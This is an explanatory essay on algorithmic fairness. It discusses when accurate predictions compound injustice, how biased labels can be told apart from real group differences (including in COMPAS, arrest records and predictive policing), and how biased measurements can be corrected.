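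Hellman concludes that if an action would compound an injustice, that is a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. In one of her examples, a person's violent partner was himself a victim of abuse. His past is a reason to give him time to seek help, but the danger he poses is a sufficient reason to leave. She thinks Amy's insurer should charge the normal price, although an insurer that did so might lose customers to its competitors unless the law required them to do the same. For Aliyah and Darnell, the answer depends on the job or the loan and on what would happen if a less qualified applicant got it. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall slightly short.

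The insurer has to take the abuse into account because it is dealing with Amy and its own decision could make the harm worse. This is different from a duty to repair past wrongs. The insurer does not owe Amy compensation for the abuse, and under this principle it would have no duty to seek out abuse victims and help them.

### The harm done by the pattern

Eidelson agrees that accurate selection can be unjust but thinks Hellman is wrong about why. His explanation begins with patterned inequality, his term for inequality in status, resources and opportunities that follows socially important lines such as race or gender. He argues that patterned inequality causes harm that an equally large inequality without such a pattern would not.

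Suppose that black applicants have had less chance, on average, to learn some skill. Employers who cannot observe the skill directly then have a reason to use race as a proxy for it. Black workers who expect this have less reason to learn the skill, so the original difference persists or grows. Segregation makes this worse, because people whose friends and neighbours are also out of work have few contacts who can help them find a job. Stigma also affects how the rest of society reacts to a group's problems, and Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

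Choosing the best candidates contributes to this process even when the choices are correct, so Eidelson's objection would apply even to an employer who knew exactly how well each applicant would perform. Real predictions make the problem worse because disadvantaged people make up a smaller share of the *predictable* best performers than of the actual best performers. In the two-score example, Group B supplies 180 of the 480 good workers (37.5 per cent) but only 100 of the 400 people hired (25 per cent).

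Eidelson says the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if the same pattern had arisen innocently. He can therefore explain cases that Hellman's principle cannot. For example, an unnecessary height requirement keeps more women than men out of a job. Nobody wronged women by making them shorter, but Eidelson objects to the requirement because it helps preserve a pattern in which men hold the better positions.

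Eidelson's argument depends on a decision's consequences. He imagines a bank whose cautious lending criteria exclude most black applicants. If the bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers defaulted and lost their homes, the pattern of racial inequality might get worse. His argument would then favour the cautious criteria, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending.

Eidelson also thinks that Hellman's cases seem wrong for reasons that have little to do with compounding. Amy is badly off through no fault of her own, which is already a reason not to burden her further. The insurer may also appear to accept domestic abuse by treating it as just another pricing variable. To separate this second worry from Hellman's, Eidelson describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because black candidates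 are, on average, less qualified. The decision does not add to any earlier wrong against her, but Eidelson finds it objectionable in the same way as the insurer's.

Aliyah's employer does not make use of injustice in this sense, since it would want skilled workers in a perfectly just society too. Eidelson gives a parallel case in which a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state cares about violence whatever its cause. In Eidelson's view, it owes this prisoner the same as any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

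According to Eidelson, Hellman has replied that such decisions do involve a wrong of their own and that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. Her principle is certainly more persuasive for Amy than for Aliyah. It is hard to see why an employer that wants a skill for ordinary reasons is implicated in a school system's failings when the entrepreneur who knowingly ruins a competitor who was robbed is not implicated in the robbery. Hellman's best answer is that the employer holds the effect of the injustice against the person who suffered it, whereas the entrepreneur may not be judging the competitor at all.

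One drawback of Eidelson's account is that the rejected applicant from B has no personal complaint, because hiring her would be good chiefly for its effect on the pattern. Someone just as poor and badly taught, whose group is not disadvantaged by such a pattern, would have no claim to similar help. Eidelson accepts this. He thinks concern for the worst off gives some support to individual claims, but not enough to justify rules against discrimination.

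### Evidence that would lose its value in a just society

A third approach is to ask why the evidence is informative. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that tell police where to go. One uses records of past crime to predict where crime will occur and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, this second system searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

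Both systems will send more police to minority neighbourhoods if more violent crime happens there. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that the violent crime rate in black American neighbourhoods is on average five times that in white ones. Both systems will therefore expose more innocent people in those neighbourhoods to stops, searches and police shootings. Even so, Loi and colleagues think most people will find the predictive system less fair.

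They object that Hellman's principle cannot explain this difference. Segregation and underfunded schools helped cause the crime, and both systems respond to it in ways that further burden the residents, so if one system compounds injustice, the other does too. Their objection to Lazar and Stone is similar. Lazar and Stone hold that a performance gap matters more when the background injustice is deeper or when injustice caused the gap, but both systems operate in the same unjust society.

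Loi and colleagues propose a counterfactual test. The first step is to identify the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative about an outcome and ask whether any part of it is unjust. If so, the second step is to imagine a similar world without that part and ask whether the evidence would still be informative. For past crime, the mechanism starts with redlining, the practice of marking black districts as unfit for mortgages. It continues through segregation, disinvestment, poor schools and unemployment to concentrated poverty and crime. Without this history, they argue, crime would probably be more evenly distributed, and old crime locations would be a poor guide to new ones. The predictive system therefore fails the test, while camera footage passes because it would help to identify suspects in any society.

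The test applies in the same way whether or not a system makes predictions. Records of theft at a busy railway station would pass even if a system used them to predict theft, because crowds attract pickpockets in just societies too. Evidence that fails the test can still be used, but the failure is a reason for caution when the evidence will support a punishment or a burden, and an additional reason to act when it will support help.

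Their medical examples show how narrow the test is. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, which is more common in some communities because of injustice. A hospital that used diabetes to allocate the drug would pass the test, because the drug would work less well in diabetics in a just society too. Now suppose patients with low incomes or unstable housing do worse on the drug because they miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. A hospital that used income or housing against them would fail, because neither would predict a worse result if everyone had equal access. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing treatment compounds injustice in both cases. They see a moral difference because the hospital could provide transport or housing support to remove the second group's difficulty, while no such help would make the drug work better in diabetics.

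Hellman can reply to the policing example that her principle supplies a reason that other reasons can outweigh, so it does not require the same verdict on both systems. Police have a very strong reason to respond to a violent crime that has just happened, and a weaker one to patrol an area because of a forecast. This would explain why the cameras are easier to justify, but not why they are *fairer*, which is what Loi and colleagues set out to explain. Readers who do not share the intuition that the cameras are fairer may see no need for a further principle.

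The counterfactual test gives mixed results when applied to Hellman's own cases. The insurer's evidence against Amy fails the test, because past abuse predicts her death as a result of men's violence against women, and the connection would disappear without that violence. The result for Darnell depends on which evidence is used. Loi and colleagues think that postcodes would stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without segregation or racial stratification, but income would presumably still predict it wherever incomes differed. The evidence against Aliyah passes, because a lack of skill would predict poor work in any society. The test therefore does not support the complaint of people who lack a useful skill because of injustice, which is the central case of social inequity.

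### Someone else's wrong, or nobody's

An employer may object that it did not underfund the schools, and Hellman does not hold it responsible for that. She argues that it is responsible for its own decision, which will either extend the harm or not.

This reply needs some limit, since almost everything people do in an unjust society affects the injustice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of Taylor Swift, who probably owes some of her success to prejudices that hold back singers who are not white, straight or conventionally good-looking. Each ticket she sells adds to an inequality that those prejudices helped create. Few people would conclude that she is wrong to sell tickets, even if they think the state should tax her profits.

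Hellman's first condition deals with this case, because prejudice against other singers is not the reason Swift sells tickets. Another example from the same paper is harder for Hellman. Unprejudiced homeowners may sell because they expect other people's racism to lower prices in their neighbourhood. They are acting on an effect of injustice, and their sales help to restore segregation. Hellman could plausibly reply that they have a reason not to sell but that the expected loss outweighs it. This would mean, however, that such reasons are very common and that people may often be right to act against them.

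It is also unclear why a victim of injustice should have a stronger claim than a victim of bad luck. Hellman raises this difficulty herself with the case of Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and older brother are in prison. He commits a crime at 18 and later applies for parole. Data suggest that people with criminal relatives reoffend more often. Many people will feel that the state should not hold his family against him, although nobody has wronged him in the case as described. Hellman leaves open whether there is a reason not to compound misfortune, but limits her argument to injustice because she is more confident of the reason not to compound injustice.

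Eidelson would say that Brett and Amy have the same claim, which comes from how badly off they are. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen offers a different explanation. She argues that citizens should be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use to predict law-breaking, and to act to avoid them. She objects to using unchosen properties, or facts that reflect distributive injustice, as evidence of law-breaking. Brett, for example, could not choose his relatives. But her argument is about distributing the burdens of law enforcement fairly, and it would be hard to extend to hiring, where employers constantly reward unchosen talents.

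If misfortune counts as well as injustice, Hellman's principle is incomplete, but the cases she describes are just as troubling. The practical effect would be larger, because decision-makers would have a reason to hesitate over many more people.

### How much anyone has to know about the cause

Hellman's principle and the counterfactual test both depend on a judgment about what caused a correlation. A lender may observe that women earn less than men, and that people who earn less repay less reliably, without knowing how much of the pay gap is due to injustice. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have. Discrimination at work probably explains part of the gap, and so may the pressures that steer women into badly paid fields. The more likely a decision is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. She allows that public policy may require more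 certainty than an individual decision.

Loi and colleagues similarly ask only for reasonable confidence. They think one can be almost certain that witnesses would still report suspects in a just society, and fairly confident that postcodes would no longer predict creditworthiness. Criminal history is a harder case. Loi and colleagues suggest that earlier convictions could well stop predicting future crime in a society without racial discrimination, whereas Eidelson thinks the link would surely exist without any injustice in who acquires a criminal record. This disagreement affects one of the most important applications of the test, because criminal history is a standard input to the risk scores that courts use.

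Eidelson avoids the problem by ignoring causes, but his argument depends on forecasts. Applying it to the cautious bank requires estimating how many new borrowers would default and how those defaults would affect the wider pattern. This may be no easier than finding out why the borrowers were poor.

### Whether the complaint presupposes equality

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a political objection. It describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of a minority. The difference disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but discrimination has left the minority worse off on these measures. The paper argues that calling this algorithm biased amounts to demanding that somebody change it. Regulators, ethics committees or campaigners who make such a demand are trying to impose their will on others, which they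 may do only if nobody could reasonably disagree with the demand. People do reasonably disagree about whether inequality is unjust in itself.

The paper illustrates the disagreement with an invented screening programme for eye disease in diabetics. Human graders detect 90 per cent of serious cases. An algorithm detects 97 per cent in ethnic group M and 100 per cent in everyone else, so every group does better than before, but M now does worse than the rest. An egalitarian will object to this gap, but someone who thinks justice requires only that everybody have adequate care need not. If the algorithm detected only 89 per cent of serious cases in M, members of that group would get less than the existing standard of care, and unrestricted use of the algorithm would be unjust under every theory the paper considers.

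In a more complicated version, members of M make up at least 20 per cent of diabetics but only 7.3 per cent of the patients whom the programme's human graders refer to specialists. Workplace discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure jobs, where they cannot afford time off for screening. The algorithm refers more of them than the graders did, but their share of referrals falls to 7.1 per cent because referrals of other patients rise by a slightly larger proportion. The paper holds that one could reasonably deny that a doctor who uses the algorithm does anything wrong, since an eye test is not a remedy for discrimination at work.

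The paper would therefore reserve the word "bias" for algorithms that are less accurate for a group, violate even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and do so because their users shirk a responsibility. That definition may be sensible, but it does not settle whether the bank should refuse the loans. Hellman's argument depends on an earlier wrong, not on equality being valuable in itself, and every theory in the dispute condemns the assault on Amy. The paper points out that even libertarians can object to fortunes that began with slavery or with laws that kept black people out of markets. The objection is stronger in Aliyah's case, because people who disagree about distributive justice will also disagree about whether her school's funding was unjust.

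Part of Eidelson's argument relies on equality of opportunity, which is open to the same dispute. Another part is only the claim that patterned inequality produces more misery and less flourishing overall. A utilitarian who assigns no value to equality could accept that claim. So could someone who believes that justice forbids only force and fraud, while still denying that a private bank has to bear the cost of reducing the misery.

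## Can anyone tell which of the two is at work?

If the employer turns down an applicant from group B, her complaint depends on whether the managers' ratings were wrong (world M) or right (world I). She cannot learn which world she lives in from the employer's files, however many workers they cover. People who study such cases therefore either assume an answer or look for evidence elsewhere.

### Accurate about what?

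The hospital's records accurately measured cost but not need, so whether records are biased depends on what they are meant to measure. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* makes the same point about the SAT, an American university entrance test. A score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT. It can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as how well that person will do at university.

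*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a similar problem in British welfare. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to find fraudulent claims. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, but the department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which also covers honest mistakes. Even if every label was correct, the labels could still be a poor guide to fraud, especially if some groups find the forms harder to fill in. Investigations later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by age, disability and other characteristics.

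Whether a measurement is biased also depends on what point in time the outcome of interest refers to. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) imagine a university that could select applicants for what they have achieved by the time they apply or for their innate potential, whatever their upbringing. A test score might be an exact measure of achievement but a badly skewed measure of potential, because a poor school lowers the score without lowering the potential.

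Whether World I is a case of measurement bias also depends on what the employer wants to know. The ratings there are correct about who can do the job today. If the employer wanted to know who would do it well after six months of training, the same ratings would be too low for group B, whose members lack only the training, and World I would be a case of measurement bias.

This flexibility can be abused, since one could turn almost any inequity into a measurement error by choosing an outcome on which the groups are equal. The Gradient doubts that a socially conscious bank manager lends according to how solvent people would have been if class did not exist. The outcome has to be something the decision depends on. An employer that runs a training scheme can honestly ask who would benefit from it, but a hospital that needs a surgeon tomorrow has to ask who can already operate.

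### Why the records cannot settle it

Suppose the employer defines a good worker as one who can do the job today. Let *p* be the share of group B who are good, and *m* the share of those good workers whom the managers wrongly rate as not good. If the managers never make the opposite mistake, the share rated good is *p*(1 − *m*), which is 30 per cent in the files. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so many combinations of *p* and *m* fit the files.

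| Good workers among B's 1,000 | Marked down | *m* | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (world I) | 0 | 0% | 300 |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 300 |
| 500 (world M) | 200 | 40% | 300 |
| 600 | 300 | 50% | 300 |

In the last row, group B is better than group A. The employer sees the same features, groups and ratings in every row, so any average, correlation, error rate or significance test calculated from them is also the same. More ratings would make the 30 per cent figure more precise but would not be evidence for one row over another.

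Even a detail in the records that seems to settle the question can fit both explanations. Suppose managers give a good rating to everyone in group A who holds a certain certificate, but to only 60 per cent of the holders in group B. Prejudice would produce this pattern if the certificate guaranteed competence, since the managers in world M mark down 40 per cent of B's good workers. Honest ratings would also produce it if the colleges open to group B taught the course badly. To choose between these explanations, someone has to know how well those colleges teach the course.

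Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) offer formal support for this in *ProbLog4Fairness*. They adapt a model by Baumann and colleagues (2023) that generates artificial data with chosen kinds of bias. The original model has one setting for wrongly recorded labels and another for labels that past injustice made worse. Adriaensen and colleagues merge the two settings, noting that they are mathematically equivalent and that the original model separates them only to show where the bias came from.

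The same model does separate the two when the distortion lies in a feature such as income. If injustice has really lowered some people's incomes, they will have more trouble repaying loans. If the records merely understate their incomes, they will repay better than other borrowers with the same recorded income. A lender could look for that pattern only if it trusted its repayment records, so this check doesn't work when the label itself is in doubt.

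A computer also cannot work out the labels' error rates while it is learning to predict. Adriaensen and colleagues note that if a program has to estimate both the error rates and the predictions from biased labels, several answers fit the data equally well, and some of them are biased. The error rates have to come from outside knowledge or from a small set of cases with correct labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* concedes that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from sound data that contain real differences between groups.

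### Two assumptions that fill the gap

Developers cannot see the true outcome, so they have to assume something about it to build their models. Friedler and colleagues identified two assumptions that computer scientists were making, often without stating them. "What you see is what you get" means that the records match the truth, apart from small errors. "We're all equal" means that the groups are nearly the same in the outcome of interest, so any large gap in the records must come from how the outcome was measured.

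Yeom and Tschantz (2018) state both assumptions exactly in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. With *Y* for the outcome, *Y′* for the label and *G* for the group, as before, the first assumption is that *Y′* = *Y* and the second is that *Y* is independent of *G*. The two can both hold, as when accurate records show no gap between groups, or both fail, as when managers exaggerate a real gap.

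Yeom and Tschantz compare the risks of each assumption using disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in a model's selections is larger than the real gap in the outcome. Suppose the employer trusts the ratings but lives in world M. A model that copies the ratings would pass an audit for equalised odds, as before, but its selections would have a 20-point gap between groups that are equally able.

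Now suppose the employer assumes equality but is in world I. It selects half of each group, so even with perfect knowledge of every worker it has to select 200 people from B who cannot do the job. Its decisions are right for everyone in A and for 80 per cent of B, an average of 90 per cent. Yeom and Tschantz prove that no model satisfying demographic parity can raise this average above 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the real gap, here 0.2.

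Some good workers in group A can also lose out. If the employer had 800 jobs and divided them equally between the groups, 100 would go to people in B who could not do the work, while 100 good workers in A would get none. Friedler and colleagues say such a process discriminates against the group that performs better.

They allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But the first reading is a factual claim that the employer could check by testing workers, and it is false in world I. The second is a moral claim about how to respond to world I, so no test of workers could refute it. An article in The Gradient calls it odd to address social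 inequality by telling an algorithm that it does not exist. A developer who enforces equal selection rates should at least know which claim is the reason for doing so.

For mixed cases, Yeom and Tschantz propose a number, α, for the share of the recorded gap that is real. If 400 workers in group B are good, the real gap is 10 of the recorded 20 points, so α is one half. A model could then select the two groups at rates up to 10 points apart without amplifying the disparity. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows the model to amplify the disparity.

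This turns a vague disagreement into one about a number, but the records are not enough to determine it. The scale also stops at 1, so it leaves out cases in which biased labels hide part of a real gap, as when costs understated the gap in illness between black and white patients.

### Arrest records

Arrest records are hard to classify because they probably combine measurement bias and social inequity. Someone has to commit an offence, someone has to notice it, and the police have to arrest a suspect. A difference between groups can arise at any of these stages.

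Part of the difference is likely to be real and to reflect social inequity, since segregation and poor schools help cause crime, as Loi and colleagues argued. But Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, so they suspect that recorded reoffending is a racially biased measure of actual reoffending. The balance between social inequity and measurement bias varies by offence.

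Recorded drug crime depends heavily on where the police look, since buyers and sellers rarely report each other. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while the police records clustered in a few areas, mostly poor and non-white. They then ran a commercial patrol-planning algorithm on the records. It would have directed police at black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

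This is good evidence of measurement bias if the outcome of interest is drug use. It is weaker if the police wanted to find street dealing, which the survey did not measure and which may be less evenly spread.

Violent crime seems a safer label, because victims often report it and police take it seriously. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They compared how often black and white offenders were arrested, using police records of violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. These records include a description of the offender even when nobody was caught. Both the size and the direction of the racial disparity depended on the type of crime and its circumstances. Arrest rates also varied greatly from place to place.

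A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate black offending would therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction. But the comparison covers only incidents that reached the police, so it cannot show differences in what victims report.

Patrols also affect the records that the next forecast uses. Suppose that people in two districts offend equally often, and that one patrol in ten finds an offence in either district. The records happen to start with 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. If the police divide 1,000 patrols in the same proportion, they find 60 more offences in the first district and 40 more in the second. The totals are now 120 and 80, so the first district still has 60 per cent of recorded crime. The new figures seem to confirm the forecast, but the police found more offences in the first district only because they patrolled it more often. If they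 had sent every patrol to the first district, the totals would be 160 and 40.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues, including Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, a district with even slightly more crime than another gradually attracts nearly all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it. A small real difference in crime can thus become a very large difference in the records.

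The patrol logs would show the error in the example, because 60 offences from 600 patrols is the same rate as 40 from 400. A file that lists only offences lacks the patrol counts.

### What the COMPAS figures could mean

The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores shows why it matters which of the two is at work. In the version of the data that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* uses, police rearrested about 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants within two years. The table gives four hypothetical scenarios for how many defendants really reoffended. In all four, police rearrest only people who have reoffended, and within each group they catch the same share of reoffenders at every level of risk. The last column gives the real chance of reoffending for defendants whose score correctly implies a 50 per cent chance of rearrest.

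| Really reoffend (white / black) | Share of reoffenders caught (white / black) | Real risk at a 50% chance of rearrest (white / black) |
|---|---|---|
| 39% / 52% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| 60% / 60% | 65% / 87% | 77% / 57% |
| 50% / 60% | 78% / 87% | 64% / 57% |
| 50% / 75% | 78% / 70% | 64% / 72% |

If the first row is right, a given score means the same risk for everyone. Black defendants then have higher false positive rates because base rates differ, and any injustice lies in the conditions behind those rates or in how the court responds to them. If the second row is right, a black defendant is less dangerous than a white one with the same score, and he can object that the court has misjudged him. If the third row is right, black defendants can make both complaints. If the fourth row is right, police miss a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, and the score understates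 black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

All four rows are consistent with the figures that ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS published, because those figures concerned rearrest. Even if one side had been entirely right about rearrest, that would not have shown what the scores implied about reoffending.

### Evidence from outside the records

The employer could learn more by properly testing a few workers than by collecting thousands of extra ratings. It might randomly choose ten workers from group B whom the managers had rated not good, and give each a fair trial at the job. In world I, all ten would fail. In world M, 200 of the 700 workers with such ratings are good, so the chance that at least one of the ten would succeed is roughly 97 per cent. If only 100 of the 700 were good, the employer would need about 30 trials for a 99 per cent chance of finding a good worker.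 It should also retest workers from group A to see whether the managers misjudged them as often.

Estimating the size of the bias takes more cases. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 people who really have the outcome are enough to estimate the share with wrong labels to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many.

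Adriaensen and colleagues also compared their method with several others on a dataset that contains both a biased prediction and the actual result for each person. To create it, Lenders and Calders (2023) primed people in a way that biased them against men, then gave them the details of 856 students and asked them to predict who would pass an exam. The actual results were known, so the bias was easy to see. Of the bias-correcting methods, Adriaensen and colleagues' was the most accurate at predicting the actual results, but the others looked better when the biased predictions were treated as the truth. Correct labels are therefore especially valuable for testing, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends that when carefully labelled data is scarce, evaluation should take priority over training.

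Sources of outside evidence vary by field. Researchers can survey people about drug use or about crimes they never reported to the police. In medicine, blood tests can find illnesses that no doctor has recorded. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey combines questionnaires with laboratory tests and physical examinations of a sample of Americans, so its measurements do not depend on who goes to the doctor. Independent sensors can reveal unequal enforcement, as mobile phones did for speeding.

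In hiring audits, researchers send employers applications that are alike except for a sign of the applicant's group. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50 per cent more calls than those with typically black names. The applicants were equal by design, so a real difference in qualifications could not explain the gap.

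This kind of audit is strong evidence that past hiring decisions are biased labels for merit, but only indirect evidence about managers' ratings of current employees. Managers who know a worker may be less prejudiced than recruiters who see only a name, or prejudiced in a different way.

An outside measure can also be biased. Friedler and colleagues cite research reporting that SAT verbal questions function differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. People may lie in surveys about drugs, and household surveys miss people who are homeless or in prison. Using several measures with different weaknesses helps. A gap that appears in arrests, victims' reports and hospital admissions for assault is harder to attribute to the police alone.

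Measurement can show at most how much of a gap is real. To call the real part social inequity, we also have to judge that unjust conditions helped cause it, and that takes evidence about schools, housing, employers or laws. If every trial worker from group B failed, the employer would know the ratings were right, but it would still have to look at who had been refused training to learn that it was in world I.

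### Testing which faults do the most damage

Outside evidence is often expensive, and several recent tests are designed to use mainly data that developers already have. Since worlds M and I produce the same data, interpreting the result of each test requires some assumption.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) took seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, employment, credit, rearrest and medical images, and deliberately altered only the training data. Some runs removed members of the disadvantaged group. Others kept them but changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones or, in the medical data, some labels from ill to healthy. The paper then measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model found.

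Biased labels usually did far more harm than leaving people out of the training data. For chest X-rays, the gap was 1 percentage point with the original data. It rose to 6 points when the researchers removed every woman from the training set, to 9 when they mislabelled a fifth of the women who had a disease, and to 48 when they mislabelled all of them. In the employment data, neither removing people nor mislabelling them made a significant difference.

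The effect was strongest where other features revealed a person's group almost perfectly, because the model could then learn to treat that group's cases differently. When a fifth of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence for excluding any group.

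These experiments treat the original labels as correct, including the rearrests in the COMPAS data, so they show how much damage added bias can do but not how much bias the labels already contained.

For that purpose, the researchers propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements to accompany a dataset. It records how unequal the groups are in size, how well the other features reveal group membership, and a measure of label bias called separation difference. To calculate separation difference, a developer trains a model and checks how often it ranks people with the favourable label above people without it. The measure is higher when the model separates the two better in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. It also rises when advantaged people with the favourable label are easier to tell from disadvantaged people without it than disadvantaged people with the label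 are from advantaged people without it. Wrong labels make people with and without the favourable label harder to tell apart. As the researchers added wrong labels, separation difference rose in nearly all the datasets, though the increase was barely noticeable in the COMPAS data.

Real differences between the groups also raise the separation difference. In the earlier two-score example, every label was correct, yet the separation difference is about 0.18 if ties count as half, where zero means no difference. A high value is therefore a reason to check the labels, but it is evidence of bias only if we assume that correct labels would be equally easy to predict in both groups.

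### Testing whether a model predicts race instead

Coston's test, published in January 2026, checks whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not be used to predict. The test applies an idea that psychologists call discriminant validity. They require a questionnaire about depression, for example, to measure depression better than it measures anxiety. Similarly, a model of success at law school should predict success better than it predicts race.

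The test first converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. It then calculates a loss for each person, which is larger the further the probability is from the actual outcome. Finally, it checks statistically whether the losses for race tend to be larger than those for the legitimate outcomes. The model passes if they do. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

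Coston tried this test on a model that used admission test scores and university grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because it predicted race better than any of the three legitimate outcomes for 91 per cent of students. A version trained to hide information about race also failed.

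The 91 per cent is less striking than it looks, because 93 per cent of the students in the data were white. After conversion, even an uninformative score would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white. For a white student, that forecast has a logarithmic loss of only 0.07, while a forecast of 50 per cent for above-median grades has a loss of 0.69. The conversion does not remove this advantage of lopsided outcomes.

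Better evidence comes from a measure that does not depend on how common each outcome is. The model scored a white student above a non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but it scored a student with good first-year grades above one without them only 63 per cent of the time.

The COMPAS scores did not pass the test for age or race when rearrest was the legitimate outcome. The result for race was extremely close, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that passing would not have shown rearrest to be a valid measure of crime. The test assumes that the legitimate outcomes reflect the real target better than race does, which is part of what people dispute about arrest data.

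Failing the test does not identify a cause either. Coston accepts that historical injustice can make race and the real outcome highly correlated. A model could therefore predict race well because prejudiced people produced its labels, or because its features correctly record the effects of segregation.

### Testing whether the label picks out similar people

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called AEquity that compares people from different groups who have the same label. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. From a small sample, the tool estimates how much data the network would need to learn the pattern in each group. If the estimates for black and white patients with the same label differ a lot, the label may apply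 to different kinds of patients in the two groups.

Gulamali and colleagues first applied this tool to the hospital data, using 1,024 patients, half of them black. Among patients predicted to have high total costs, the estimates for black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed nearly 40 per cent more data than the other. Among those predicted to have many chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this measure, the chronic-conditions label was less biased, as the original researchers had also found. Differences remained among low-risk patients under every label, but were smaller for chronic conditions than for costs.

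That is an encouraging result for a small sample, but Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was better. They also used the tool to decide whose chest X-rays to collect, and the gap in accuracy between black and white patients shrank by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis. They did not test the X-ray labels for bias, because no gold-standard labels were available, and they acknowledge that developers need such labels once the tool has found a distortion. The tool also cannot confirm why a difference exists. Its results might suggest, for instance, that black patients' illnesses are more advanced because they lack access to care, but nobody could verify that without data on access.

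The main assumption is that a good label picks out similar people in every group. This is often reasonable in medicine, since equally sick patients should resemble each other in many ways, but it can fail even when the label is correct. For example, the good workers in group B may have learned the job informally while those in group A took a course, so their records would differ even if every rating were right.

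In the tool's third application, Gulamali and colleagues used it on 47,261 people from the national health survey to choose between predicting death within one year, within five years and over other periods. Black and white participants differed least under the five-year label, so the tool treated that label as the least biased. Yet a record that someone died within one year can be just as accurate as one for five years. If black and white people who die early differ because they had different illnesses or received different care, the one-year label may be recording a real inequality in how people die.

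## How can a biased measurement be corrected?

Suppose the employer gives some workers a fair trial at the job and learns that it is in world M, where managers marked down 200 of group B's 500 good workers. It wants a model that predicts who can do the job rather than whom the managers would rate highly. Its options differ in how much it has to assume about the managers' errors. It can train on a better label without knowing how the old one went wrong, but to correct the old ratings mathematically, it has to know how often they are wrong and for whom.

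### Training on a better label

The most direct remedy is to stop using the biased label, as Obermeyer's team did when it helped replace cost with a measure that included health. A team that included Obermeyer and Mullainathan later applied the same idea to knee pain in a 2021 study.

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grade may miss physical damage that is more common in black patients, which would make it a biased label for damage. These explanations call for different treatment, since surgery can help only if the problem is in the knee.

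The team had X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had the disease or were at high risk of it, along with their answers to a questionnaire that scores pain in each knee from 0 (worst) to 100. The team trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray. The network learned to reproduce the doctors' gradings as a secondary task, but never received them as inputs. The team trained and tuned it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295. The team then calculated how much of the gap in pain between groups disappears among knees with equal damage, as measured by the doctors' grade or by the network.

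| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by doctors' grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

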